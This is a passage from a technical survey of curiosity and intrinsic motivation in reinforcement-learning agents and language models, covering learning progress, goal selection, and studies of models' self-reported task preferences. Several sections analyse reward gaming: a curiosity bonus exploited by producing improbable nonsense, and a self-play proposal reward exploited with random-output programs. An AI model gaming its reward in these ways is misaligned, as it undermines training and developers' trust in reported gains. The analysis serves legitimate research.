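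The researchers then fitted models to the players' choices. The best models included both a player's share of correct guesses and the recent change in that share, which is called learning progress. People therefore seem to track their progress without being asked. Of the 186 players who could do as they liked, 52 mastered all three learnable families.

But learning progress does not explain everything. The other 196 players, who were told to learn as much as possible for a test, spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other and well above the 25% expected by chance. Players without this instruction spent 23% of their turns there. People who try hard to learn can evidently get stuck on something unlearnable, at least for 250 turns, perhaps because they take a low score as a sign that they need more practice.

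Other experiments support a role for learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), people stayed longer with a learnable but noisy sequence of events when they were making more progress. When they moved on, the progress they expected and the novelty of the options both influenced what they chose next. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found the same two influences in 102 four-year-olds looking for hidden characters on a touchscreen.

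It is less clear which formula for learning progress people follow. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for a version that also responds to getting worse, and call for new experiments to tell the rival versions apart. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, propose that people also respond to latent progress, which they can infer, before their results improve, from knowing how their actions and surroundings work. Suppose opening the puzzle box takes four moves, and someone has worked out three. Their measured progress is zero because they have never opened the box, but they know they are getting closer.

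To test this, the researchers let people choose among goals of varying difficulty, some of which built on others. The results support the proposal. If they are right, a formula based only on changes in the success rate leaves out something that guides people's choices.

Comparing agents with people assumes that people provide a single standard, which may be untrue. Gruaz and colleagues list experiments in which novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress or empowerment accounted for human exploration. They suggest that the explanation varies because different environments favour different ways of exploring. People also bring a lifetime of knowledge to a game, so an agent without that knowledge could be just as curious and still behave quite differently.

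### Tasks that come after free exploration

A third criterion asks how well free exploration prepares an agent for tasks it does not yet know about. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, describe it as two phases. In the intrinsic phase, a robot explores with no set task. In the extrinsic phase, it has to achieve goals that the experimenter draws at random from all those a user might choose. The robot's score is

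score = average, over goals g drawn from τ, of the expected R(g)

Here τ is the probability distribution of the goals, and R(g) is the total reward the robot earns when its policy pursues goal g. The best settings for the controller maximise this score.

This is a predictive test, and the circularity argument largely does not apply to it, because the robot cannot train on goals it has not seen. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports a related effect in language models, which improved more when rewards began only after a period of unrewarded learning than when they were given throughout.

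The result depends heavily on τ. Suppose one robot spent its free time on the puzzle box and another watched the screen. Both can turn on the lamp every time, but the first fetches a tool from the box in 90% of attempts and the second in 30%. If the owner asks for the lamp and the tools equally often, their scores are 0.95 and 0.65. If the owner asks for the lamp nine times in ten, the scores are 0.99 and 0.93, and the first robot's curiosity seems to have made little difference.

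In a laboratory, an experimenter can choose τ to cover most of the tasks possible there. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that a robot in the real world could learn an unlimited number of things. It may therefore explore a small part of the world thoroughly and still be unable to do what its user asks. Nobody could list all the possible tasks there, so the experimenter has to decide which ones matter. The score then reflects how well the robot's exploration happened to match that decision.

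The formula also doesn't count what happens during exploration unless it affects later tasks. It penalizes the robot for breaking the cabinet only if τ includes goals that need the cabinet whole. Baldassarre and colleagues themselves describe a similar problem, in which a robot searches a personal bag or breaks fragile objects while it explores.

### Many generated environments

Because the results depend heavily on the environment, Gruaz and colleagues generated thousands of environments and varied their features one at a time. The basic ones had 100 situations, most of them in four "rooms" joined by corridors. The agents differed only in their intrinsic reward. They all remembered everything and planned with the same algorithm, using a world model they learned as they went.

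The researchers judged the agents on three possible purposes of curiosity: discovering every situation, building an accurate world model, and visiting all situations equally often. The third is useful if the world changes, because an agent that regularly returns to every place will notice what is new there. The table shows how some features of the environment affected the results over 2,000 steps.

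| Feature | What it does | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary rooms and corridors | Novelty, surprise and information gain discover situations about equally fast |
| Sink | Many actions elsewhere lead back to one room | Novelty discovers situations fastest |
| Source | One room has exits to everywhere | Surprise and information gain build better models than novelty |
| Randomness | Actions in one room have unpredictable results | Surprise does badly at visiting all situations equally |

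Changing only the layout of the corridors could reverse the ranking of the rewards. In a straight line of situations with many actions leading back to a sink, novelty was among the best rewards for discovery and for the accuracy of the model. It became one of the worst when the researchers rearranged the same number of situations into a branching tree. An agent that seeks novel situations may miss whole branches because it prefers a known route to a rarely visited place over an action it has never tried. An earlier experiment had found that novelty was the main drive of human exploration, but its environment resembled the straight line, so Gruaz and colleagues recommend repeating it with a branching one.

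The averages over 135 further types of environment were more consistent. Information gain did best at discovery and model accuracy, and novelty did best at equal visiting. An agent that sought a mixture of the two was almost always close to the best on all three. Empowerment did badly everywhere because its agents avoided unfamiliar places, as Salge and colleagues had warned. The researchers stress that empowerment was never meant to encourage exploration, so this result counts against using it to measure curiosity, but not against using it to measure control.

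Some of this success is close to circular, however. If P(s) is the share of time an agent spends in situation s over the long run, its average novelty reward is

average of −log P(s) = −Σ P(s) log P(s)

This measure is the entropy of the agent's visits, which is highest when the agent visits every situation equally often. With 100 situations, the maximum is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Rewarding novelty is almost the same as rewarding this entropy, so an agent that seeks novelty spreads its visits evenly almost by definition. Gruaz and colleagues point out this connection and a similar one between information gain and model accuracy. They add that neither connection guarantees good results for an agent that still has much to learn and gives more weight to the near future.

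The tests with extrinsic rewards are more independent. In some, the reward was there from the start and the agent had to find it. In others, it appeared after 2,000 steps, and the agent either was told where it was or had to discover it. Information gain did best when the reward was there from the start and when the agent was told the location of a late one. Novelty did best when a late reward appeared without notice. The mixture again did well in all three cases, this time with three parts information gain to one part novelty.

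This is better evidence than a single game can provide, because the comparison covers many environments and shows which features matter. However, it still concerns small artificial worlds and agents with perfect memory. The averages also depend on which environments the generator produces and how often, so choosing τ is still a problem, though the choice is now explicit.

### Specific curiosity

In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady and colleagues (2022) doubt an assumption behind every criterion so far: that a reward for reaching certain situations could in principle amount to curiosity. They argue that intrinsic rewards poorly match specific curiosity, the desire to find out one particular thing. Specific curiosity is directed at something the person does not yet know, and it ends once they find out. People also expose themselves to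 it voluntarily, for example by opening a mystery novel. It is short-lived but supports coherent learning over a long time.

Suppose the robot hears something rattle inside the closed puzzle box. If it were curious in this sense, it would want to know what was rattling, and it would lose interest once it had opened the box and seen the loose tool. A count bonus rewards the robot for opening the box only because it has rarely done so, and would reward breaking the cabinet just as much if that were equally rare. The bonus also gives the robot a reason to come back after it has found the tool, since a second look still earns 0.71.

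The situation that arouses curiosity differs from the one that satisfies it. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a simple agent that separates the two, unlike agents with ordinary intrinsic rewards. The agent pursues a particular target, loses interest once it reaches that target, and voluntarily seeks out situations that arouse its curiosity. The paper presents the agent as a proof of concept, so it shows that a program can have these properties but not that they would improve learning in larger environments.

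A signal need not reproduce curiosity to be useful. A designer who adds a bonus so that an agent finds the keys in Montezuma's Revenge does not care whether the agent loses interest as a reader would. Ady and colleagues observe that much research on intrinsic reward never mentions curiosity. Specific curiosity is also not the only kind. Someone browsing in a bookshop may be looking for nothing in particular, and a novelty bonus matches that kind of curiosity better.

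The reply works for claims about usefulness, but those claims need their own evidence, and the results across 60 Atari games show that a bonus can easily do as much harm as good. The reply doesn't support the claim that an agent with a large bonus is more curious than one with a small bonus. To support that claim, researchers would have to show that the bonus predicts behaviour typical of curiosity, such as losing interest once a question is answered, in agents that did not train on the bonus. None of the comparisons between agents and people described here tested this.

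## Measuring motivation and curiosity in language models

Most of the measures described so far assume an agent with an intrinsic reward, or at least a world model that changes as the agent learns. A language model in use usually has neither. It takes a text as input, called the context, and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, and they normally stay fixed afterwards.

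A language-model agent consists of a model and a program that carries out the model's commands and adds the results to its context. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities could calculate the surprisal of each result, but that number would not affect what the agent does next. Learning progress is harder to apply, because any improvement in the agent's predictions comes from the longer context and is lost when the program clears that context. Empowerment is easier to apply, as Song and colleagues showed, because it depends only on actions and what follows them.

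Researchers have therefore tried other approaches. Some ask models about their motivation and let them choose between tasks, some count behaviour that looks curious, and some examine how an agent selects its actions.

### Ratings and choices

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, researchers asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, from explaining code to counting to a billion, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 when a model rated the same tasks again in a separate session. The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings. Coding tasks tended to score high and repetitive ones low.

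Another language model graded the work. Its grades correlated at 0.33 with the ratings models gave before a task and at 0.41 with the ratings they gave afterwards. The second correlation may be higher because the models could see their finished answers. Ability could also explain part of both correlations. Some tasks required physical actions or broke ethical rules, and these would probably get low ratings and poor grades even if motivation had no effect on the work.

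The researchers also gave the models 1,500 pairs of tasks, told them to pick one from each pair and do it, and stopped each model once it had chosen. Each pair came up twice. When a model chose the same task both times, its separate rating of that task was on average 12 points higher than its rating of the other. When its choices differed, the two ratings did not differ significantly.

Other studies give reasons to be careful with models' self-reports. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had each model answer 300 questions about its habits 30 times. The answers formed five scales with reliabilities of at least 0.93, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. On the scale for how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with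 language models' ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings. The motivation study used a language model as its judge, so it may have found more agreement between self-reports and behaviour than human judges would have. However, Contreras compared models, while the motivation study compared tasks. A model might describe its general character inaccurately and still predict which tasks it will do well.

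Specific questions seem to predict a model's behaviour better than general ones. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) asked 11 models what they intended to do in a task, such as a card game with risky choices, and then had them do it in the same conversation. On three of the four tasks, the correlation between intention and behaviour averaged 0.40, about as high as in people. Broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation held for some behaviours but collapsed for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with others to please them. The motivation ratings were specific, which is a strength, but they came from separate conversations. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly even when the test scenarios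 closely matched the self-report statements.

### Imitation as an explanation

A language model produces both its ratings and its choices as text, so the match between them could still come from imitating what people write about the tasks they enjoy or avoid.

The motivation study contains some evidence of imitation. The researchers asked 162 people about 60 of the tasks. Some judged how motivated a typical person would be to do them, and others judged how motivated a typical AI system would be. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the judgements about people and 0.39 with those about AI, although the two sets of judgements were unrelated. The models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, and gave higher ratings when the prompt promised them $1,000. The researchers suggest that the human-like part of the ratings comes from text about people, and the rest from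 later training as an assistant. A model could learn to give such ratings from either source without being motivated to do the tasks.

The five models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are several generations old, dating from 2024 and early 2025. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models, up to GPT-5.4, and required them to start the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. For the same output lengths, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as converting Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. In models with greater general capability, this difference was larger and preferences were stronger and more consistent.

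Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain such preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But a model could pick up a dislike of tedium from human writing. The models' preference for technical work over real-estate work is harder to trace to either training objectives or human writing. Models also strongly preferred questions that a program had written to match what they produce when free to write anything. This finding may partly reflect wording, since the comparison questions came from the website Quora and the models preferred well-written questions in general.

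*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in two models that predicted which task they would choose, and changing its strength changed their choices. The choices therefore seem to depend on an internal evaluation of the options, and not just on habits of phrasing. But the same pattern also predicted choices when the models played other characters, so the evaluation may belong to the character the model is playing, normally a helpful assistant. This would make imitation and motivation hard to separate, because a model could imitate a motivated character by representing what that character wants.

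### Ignoring the answer

Researchers can test a model's behaviour without asking it about itself. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) studied what they call environmental curiosity, the ability to recognise and investigate something unexpected but relevant. They took three existing sets of tasks for agents and planted the complete solution to each task. In two of the sets, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. In the third, it was a command whose documentation stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted separately how often agents came across the solution and how often they tried to use it.

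| Set of tasks | Type of task | Runs that found the solution | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a computer's command line | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Everyday tasks in simulated apps | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The ranges cover three models. For one of them, gpt-oss-120b, the documentation appeared in 97.5% of AppWorld runs, and the model used the command in 0.5% of them.

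Engländer and colleagues checked several other explanations. Changing the file's name made little difference, even when the new name told the agent to read the file first. The agents could also use the solution, since gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of Terminal-Bench runs when instructed to. To find out whether agents suspected a trap, the researchers had a language model classify the reasoning two models wrote after finding a solution they didn't use. It found no such suspicion. In 50% to nearly 100% of these cases, depending on the model and the tasks, the models never mentioned the solution in their reasoning.

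The setup affected the results. gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs when it reasoned more before each action, compared with 11% otherwise. An instruction to investigate every file also raised the rate, from 23% to 37%. Adding an editing tool helped agents fix software but made them less likely to use a solution they had found. Making the model's choice of tokens more random had almost no effect, so too little variety in output does not explain the agents' lack of interest.

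The test doesn't cleanly separate intrinsic from extrinsic motivation, though, because using the solution helps with the task, so an agent driven entirely by extrinsic reward would also have good reason to open the file. Planting something interesting but useless would separate the two better. An agent might also leave the solution alone because using it seemed like cheating. Few agents wrote that they preferred their own approach (at most 4.9% of the classified cases), but the classifier was given only the reasoning they had written down. The three models were also well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which may notice more.

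### Asking questions

The obvious way to measure curiosity in conversation is to count questions. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) measured how often a model's reply contained at least one question that sought information. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as curious only if it explores something, for example by asking for an explanation, an alternative or the assumptions behind a claim. This excludes questions that keep the conversation going, such as "Would you like me to continue?", and questions that help the model do its job, such as one about the format of an essay.

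By this standard, 17–28% of the questions in four collections of conversations were curious. A language model sorted the questions, and its labels for whether a question was curious matched those of human annotators 92% of the time. People wrote the assistant's replies in one collection, so only the other three show how models behave.

Borah and colleagues also compared users' replies to curious questions with replies to other questions in similar exchanges. Replies to the curious questions were generally longer and showed more signs of exploration. However, these users may have been more interested in the topic to begin with, and a separate analysis of later turns found less curiosity in the first three replies after a curious question. In a further study, 50 people compared direct answers with questions for various requests. They mostly preferred the direct answer, but more often picked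 the curious question as the one that would make them want to keep thinking.

Many of the questions that count as curious under this measure are good at arousing curiosity in the user, which doesn't require the model to be curious. For example, a teacher who asks "What assumptions are you making?" may already know the answer and want the student to find it. Borah and colleagues use the term "curiosity" only for observable behaviour.

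### Five conditions for a curious agent

A computational definition looks at what produces the behaviour. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, whose co-authors include Schmidhuber, propose five conditions based on the earlier research on artificial curiosity:

1. **Predict the environment.** The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Predictions about its own output do not count.
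2. **Update from interaction.** These predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
3. **Act to learn.** The agent chooses actions partly according to how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. **Retain the improvement.** What the agent has learned remains available after the observations have left its context.
5. **Choose what to investigate.** The agent decides for itself what is worth predicting.

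An agent that meets the first four is curious within a subject someone else has set. The fifth is necessary only for open-ended curiosity.

Amayuelas and colleagues claim that current language-model agents explore by sampling and are not curious. Such an agent may try many ideas, but it gets them by repeatedly sampling from the probabilities that its fixed weights produce. Giving it a memory is not enough to make it curious. Voyager, an agent that saves useful code for later, does not score its predictions about the world or choose actions to improve them. The AI Scientist generates hypotheses and runs experiments, but it works on a problem that people have defined.

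WorldLLM is one system that comes close. It keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment works, revises them after each round of observations, and chooses actions using rewards based on how well the hypotheses predict what happens. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, it meets the first four conditions without any change to the language model's weights. Fixed weights therefore don't rule a system out, as long as another part of it learns.

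The broad claim about current agents is less secure than these individual verdicts. An outsider can inspect WorldLLM's hypotheses, but an ordinary agent might make and use predictions hidden inside its neural network. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in such a case one can conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. They suggest tests that do not require looking inside the network. One offers the agent two actions equally useful for its task and checks whether it prefers the more informative one. Another clears the agent's context but keeps its long-term memory, then checks whether its predictions are still as good.

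### Learning within the context

A language model's predictions can improve during a task even though its weights do not change. If the context contains ten examples of an unfamiliar rule, the model will often predict the eleventh correctly. This is called in-context learning, and it seems to meet the second condition. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that it may meet the first two conditions, but they argue that it fails the third because nothing makes the model choose actions to improve its predictions. They argue that it also fails the fourth because the learning does not last beyond the context.

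Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tried to supply what the third condition asks for. They used two programs. One was a predictor with fixed weights that learned only from its context. The other chose what to observe, and its training rewarded each observation by how much it helped the predictor with later ones:

reward = sum over later observations of [log p(later observation | full context) − log p(later observation | context without this observation)]

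Suppose the robot can set the lamp's switch up or down and does not know which position turns the lamp on. Trying either position reveals the answer. On the second trial, the predictor gives the correct outcome a probability of 1 if its context includes the first trial and 1/2 if it does not, so the first trial earns a reward of 1 bit. The first trial earns nothing more from the third trial onward, because the second would have revealed the answer without it. The predictor already knows that the screen's 16 patterns are equally likely, so it gives each a probability of 1/16 with or without an earlier look, and the reward is zero.

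This works well when the result of an action depends only on the action and on fixed facts about the world, as in many experiments. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the average reward then approaches the true information gain as the sequence of observations gets longer. They tested the reward on estimating an unknown function, playing the code-breaking game Mastermind and discovering how potions transform stones. When they added noise, programs trained on surprisal did worse than random choice, while those trained on the new reward still did well.

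The result does not extend to all environments. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that when actions can change the state of the world, no reward based on a limited number of the predictor's probabilities equals information gain on average in every environment. An observation can improve later predictions just by revealing the current state. If a child flips the lamp's switch at random moments, seeing the lamp lit helps the robot predict what it will see a moment later, but teaches it nothing about how the lamp works. Most of what agents do, such as editing files and sending messages, changes the state of the world.

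The predictors were also small networks trained for each type of problem. General language models often give less reliable probabilities. Even so, the experiments show that a program can choose actions for what a predictor will learn from them, even when the predictor's weights never change. The fourth condition is still unmet, but it is the most debatable. A person with severe amnesia who wants to know what is in a parcel seems curious, even though they will soon forget the answer.

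### Curiosity bonuses in training

Researchers can also add an intrinsic reward while a language model is still in training. Developers often train models on problems with answers that a program can check, and reward correct answers. The model may then settle too early on a few ways of solving problems. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for "curiosity-driven exploration", add a bonus for answers that the model itself finds improbable:

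bonus = average of −log p(token) over the tokens in the answer

This is the surprisal formula applied to the model's own output. For the robot, the equivalent would be a reward for making movements it rarely makes, whatever happens to the lamp or the puzzle box. Amayuelas and colleagues give it as an example of a signal that fails their first condition, though they accept that it can be useful.

A signal of this kind is easy to game, because the model controls what is being scored. To get a high surprisal from the world, an agent has to find something unpredictable, such as the screen. To get one from its own output, it only has to write something strange. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the bonus in proportion to the size of the task reward, r:

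total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × bonus)

Here ω sets the weight of the bonus, α scales it and κ sets the cap. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = α = 1 and κ = 4. Without the cap, a wrong but very improbable answer with a bonus of 1.5 would receive 0.5, so the model would be rewarded for writing nonsense. The cap limits the bonus to 0.25, which lowers that answer's reward to −0.75. The model still has an incentive to give improbable answers, since a correct one can receive up to 1.25, but every wrong answer receives less than every correct one.

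Dai and colleagues tested the bonus on a small model, and it raised the average score on four sets of mathematics problems from 48.2 to 50.6. Reducing the bonus later in training mattered as much as capping it. When they kept its weight ω constant, the average stayed at 48.2. The bonus also helped keep the model's confidence a guide to whether its answer was correct, because confident mistakes got a smaller bonus than less confident ones.

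A second version in the same study comes closer to curiosity about the world. Several networks estimate the reward an answer will receive, and the bonus depends on how much they disagree. The checking program is outside the model, so these networks are at least predicting something other than the model's own words. With 16 networks, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6, using a different training algorithm.

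### Where the definitions disagree

Amayuelas and colleagues explain their conditions using a setting in which a language-model agent helps scientists test a new material. Suppose such an agent is told to open every file it comes across and to question the scientists' assumptions. It finds an old data file that nobody mentioned, reads it and changes its plan, then asks what else could explain the last result. This agent would do well on both behavioural measures, because it uses what it finds and its question counts as curious.

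The same agent generates hypotheses by sampling and tests them in whatever order they appear. It doesn't predict the result of an experiment or consider which one it would learn most from, and it keeps nothing when the program clears its context. It therefore doesn't meet the computational definition of curiosity. Adding a sentence to the instructions made the agent more curious under the behavioural definition, as it did in the tests with planted solutions, but under the computational definition it only changed what the agent does.

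Scientists who want the agent to notice a forgotten data file have little reason to care why it opens the file. The reason matters more in an archive with a million files, where the agent cannot open them all. An agent that estimates how much it could learn from each file can use those estimates to choose which to open. The agent here has only its task and the habits it learned in training to guide its choice.

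## How agents generate goals, and which goals they choose

A robot can find a lamp interesting without having any goal. To set out to light the lamp, it needs some way to represent a future in which the lamp is lit and to tell whether that future has arrived. Colas and colleagues therefore define a goal as a pair:

goal = (representation, test of success)

A goal consists of a representation and a test of success. The representation is a compact description that the agent can feed into its policy, such as a sentence, an image or a target position. The test is a function that scores the result. For "light the lamp", it could return 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 if it is dark. For "move the tool to this spot", it could return the negative of the remaining distance. A goal is self-generated if the agent itself produced or selected it, with its own test of success.

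Choosing a goal can mean several things. The robot might pick from a list that somebody else wrote, or invent a goal that is on no list, such as propping the puzzle box open with a tool. It might also break an assigned task into sub-goals. If the owner asks for a tool, the robot may decide to open the box first, but it is still serving the owner's request. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) observes that agents built to choose sub-goals usually do so to reach a higher goal that an engineer imposed. Finally, an agent could in principle set its own final ends, the things it pursues for their own sake. A robot that practises opening the box because its designer rewards learning progress has chosen what to practise, but the designer chose the final end.

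Colas and colleagues call a system "autotelic" if the agent selects its own goals, even if people wrote all the goals and tests. Whether a system qualifies also depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, selects at the start of each training episode how much weight to give intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Its designers treated the selection mechanism as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that the same program is autotelic if one counts the mechanism as part of the agent and the weight as a goal.

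### The autotelic loop

An autotelic agent repeats six steps:

1. **Represent.** The agent has a way to describe possible goals, which it may have learned from experience.
2. **Generate.** It produces candidate goals, for example by recombining old ones.
3. **Select.** It picks one, at random or by some measure such as learning progress.
4. **Pursue.** It acts, using a policy that takes both the current situation and the goal as input.
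5. **Judge.** It applies the goal's test to what happened and gives itself a reward.
6. **Update.** It uses the result to improve its policy, and possibly its goals, its tests and its rule for selecting goals.

The last two steps allow the agent to learn from failure. Suppose the robot tries to fetch a hammer from the puzzle box and comes back with a wrench. The attempt fails the hammer test but passes the wrench test, so the robot can store it as an example of how to fetch a wrench. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling. It makes practice with many goals much more efficient, because almost every attempt achieves some goal.

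Few systems learn every part of the loop. In most, people supply the representations and the tests, and the agent learns only which goals to practise and how to reach them.

### CURIOUS and the choice of what to practise

CURIOUS is an early example of an agent that selects goals by learning progress. It controls a simulated robot arm at a table with two cubes. Its designers defined four kinds of goal by hand: moving the gripper to a point, pushing a cube to a point, picking up a cube and placing it somewhere, and stacking one cube on the other. The agent selects a kind of goal and then a random target, such as a point on the table.

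To track its skill, the agent uses about 10% of its episodes as tests of itself. Its learning progress, LP, on each kind of goal is the change in its success rate between two windows of tests. It selects kind i with probability

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP of i| / sum of |LP| over all kinds

N is the number of kinds of goal, and ε is the share of choices the agent makes at random. Suppose the robot in the room has four kinds of goal and ε is 0.4. Its progress is 0 on lighting the lamp, which it has mastered, and on making the screen show a certain pattern, which it can't control. Its progress is 0.3 on fetching a tool and 0.1 on putting one back. The robot then practises fetching 55% of the time and putting back 25%. The lamp and the screen get 10% each, which is enough for the robot to notice if its progress on either begins to change.

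The arm learned to control its gripper, then to push, then to pick and place, and finally to stack, without anyone scheduling these stages. In one run, its skill at picking and placing dropped after about 80,000 episodes. Because the formula uses the absolute value of progress, the drop led the agent to practise that skill more.

Colas and colleagues also measured how quickly CURIOUS recovered from a sensory failure. After the agent had learned four kinds of goal, they shifted its perception of one cube's position. CURIOUS took 43,000 episodes to regain 95% of its earlier performance, compared with 78,000 for an agent that selected goals at random. In another test, they added up to seven impossible kinds of goal, which involved moving cubes that the arm couldn't reach. With all seven, an agent that selected goals at random would spend only 4/11 (36%) of its practice on goals it could learn.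 The advantage of CURIOUS grew with the number of impossible goals.

These experiments show that an agent can manage its own practice, but not that it can invent the goals it practises. The agent could never decide to sweep the cubes off the table, because it could not represent that goal. Later work has mostly enlarged the set of goals available to the agent. MAGELLAN, by Gaven and colleagues, uses learning progress to select among tens of thousands of goals written in words, but it does not generate those goals either.

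### Goals from a language model

A language model can supply goals that nobody listed. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, argue that an agent learning in isolation has little chance of arriving at goals people care about, because people get most of their goals from one another. They used a language model as a crude substitute for this cultural influence. Their agent, LMA3, lives in a text game set in a kitchen, where it can take 25 actions per episode. ChatGPT, in a version from early 2023, has three jobs:

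- As a **goal generator**, it reads the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already reached. It then proposes a harder goal and breaks it into two to four familiar ones.
- As a **relabeller**, it reads what the agent did and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, whether or not it was trying to.
- As a **judge**, it decides which goals the agent reached.

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions. Some were simple, such as slicing a yellow potato. Others used ideas that are not in the game's vocabulary, such as wasting food or tidying up. For comparison, the researchers listed 69 goals that people might have in the game's kitchen. They searched LMA3's stored action sequences with an exact test and found sequences that achieved 98% of these goals, although LMA3 had never seen the list.

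The number of distinct skills is lower than 9,000, because "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two goals. The kitchen was also identical in every episode, so the agent could master a goal by storing the shortest sequence of actions that had worked. The more ambitious goals were less varied. For these, the goal generator always proposed some kind of meal and changed only the ingredients or a theme such as "colourful". The researchers attribute this to the limited kitchen environment.

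The researchers' choice of examples also affected the variety of the agent's goals more than the goal generator did. Adding the generator increased variety only slightly. Variety increased more, and for longer, when the researchers replaced 11 simple examples in the relabeller's instructions with 11 more abstract ones, such as finding out whether there is anything on a key holder.

The judge also made mistakes. On 100 episodes labelled by people, it missed 9% of successes and counted 9% of failures as successes. These rates matter most for hard goals. If the agent succeeds in one attempt out of ten, the judge will correctly accept 9.1% of all attempts and wrongly accept 8.1%. Nearly half of the agent's apparent successes would then be false, and it would learn from them as if they were real.

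Learning progress can show which tasks an agent is able to learn, but not which are worth learning. OMNI, a method that Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced, therefore also uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, and directs the agent to tasks that are both learnable and interesting. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, also has a model write the code for new environments. Both methods assume that a model trained on human text has absorbed human notions of what is interesting. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* that researchers had adopted this assumption without directly comparing the goals that models and people choose.

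### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own problems and learn by solving them, so that it would not need collections of problems written by people. Every problem concerns a short computer program, an input and the resulting output. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The model may have to predict the output 7, find an input that produces 7, or write the program after seeing several inputs and outputs.

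Training repeats the following steps:

1. The model looks at a few of its past problems and proposes a different one.
2. A computer runs the proposed program. It rejects programs that fail, use forbidden functions or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The model tries to solve the problem several times, and the computer checks its answers.
4. The model receives one reward for the quality of its proposal and another for correct answers. The same network learns from both.

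The reward for a proposal is 0 if every attempt fails and otherwise 1 − p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed.

| Success rate | Reward for proposing the problem |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues explain that the formula favours problems of moderate difficulty. Taken literally, it favours the hardest problem that the model ever solves, since a success rate of 0.01 would earn 0.99. But the model makes only a limited number of attempts, and a very hard problem will often defeat all of them and earn nothing. With n attempts and a true success rate of p, the average reward is

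(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at 0.65, when p is about 0.26. For a problem with a true success rate of 0.01, it is only 0.07. The formula therefore favours moderately hard problems in practice, but the best level of difficulty depends on the number of attempts.

Zhao and colleagues describe the model as proposing tasks that maximise its learning progress, but the formula measures how hard a problem is now, not whether the model is getting better at it. If the robot's goal were to make the screen show one of its first four patterns, it would succeed a quarter of the time by luck. The formula would give that goal a reward of 0.75 indefinitely, even though the robot's learning progress would average zero. Running each program twice removes most programs with random outputs, though one that tossed a coin would still pass half the time. A program that scrambles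 its input and returns a number from 0 to 3 would also pass. If the model could only guess the answer, it would be right about a quarter of the time, and the proposal would keep earning a high reward.

The method worked well on the small models of early 2025. It raised the average score of a model with seven billion weights, already trained on a great deal of code, from 40.2 to 50.4 on standard tests of coding and mathematics. The best comparable model trained on problems from people scored 48.6. The gain in mathematics was especially large, from 23.9 to 39.1, although the self-made problems were all about code.

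It is less clear how much of this came from learning to choose good problems. In a separate test with a related model, the full method scored 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues had the model propose problems but trained it only to solve them, it scored 45.4. Removing the past problems from its instructions reduced the score to 43.8. Showing the model its earlier problems, so that it could propose different ones, seems to have mattered more than the reward in the table.

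Absolute Zero generates its own problems, but in a form the researchers fixed. The model can't switch to another kind of task, such as writing a story, or change what counts as a correct answer. It also starts with knowledge from human text and code, so "zero" means only that this stage of training uses no outside problems.

### Six potions

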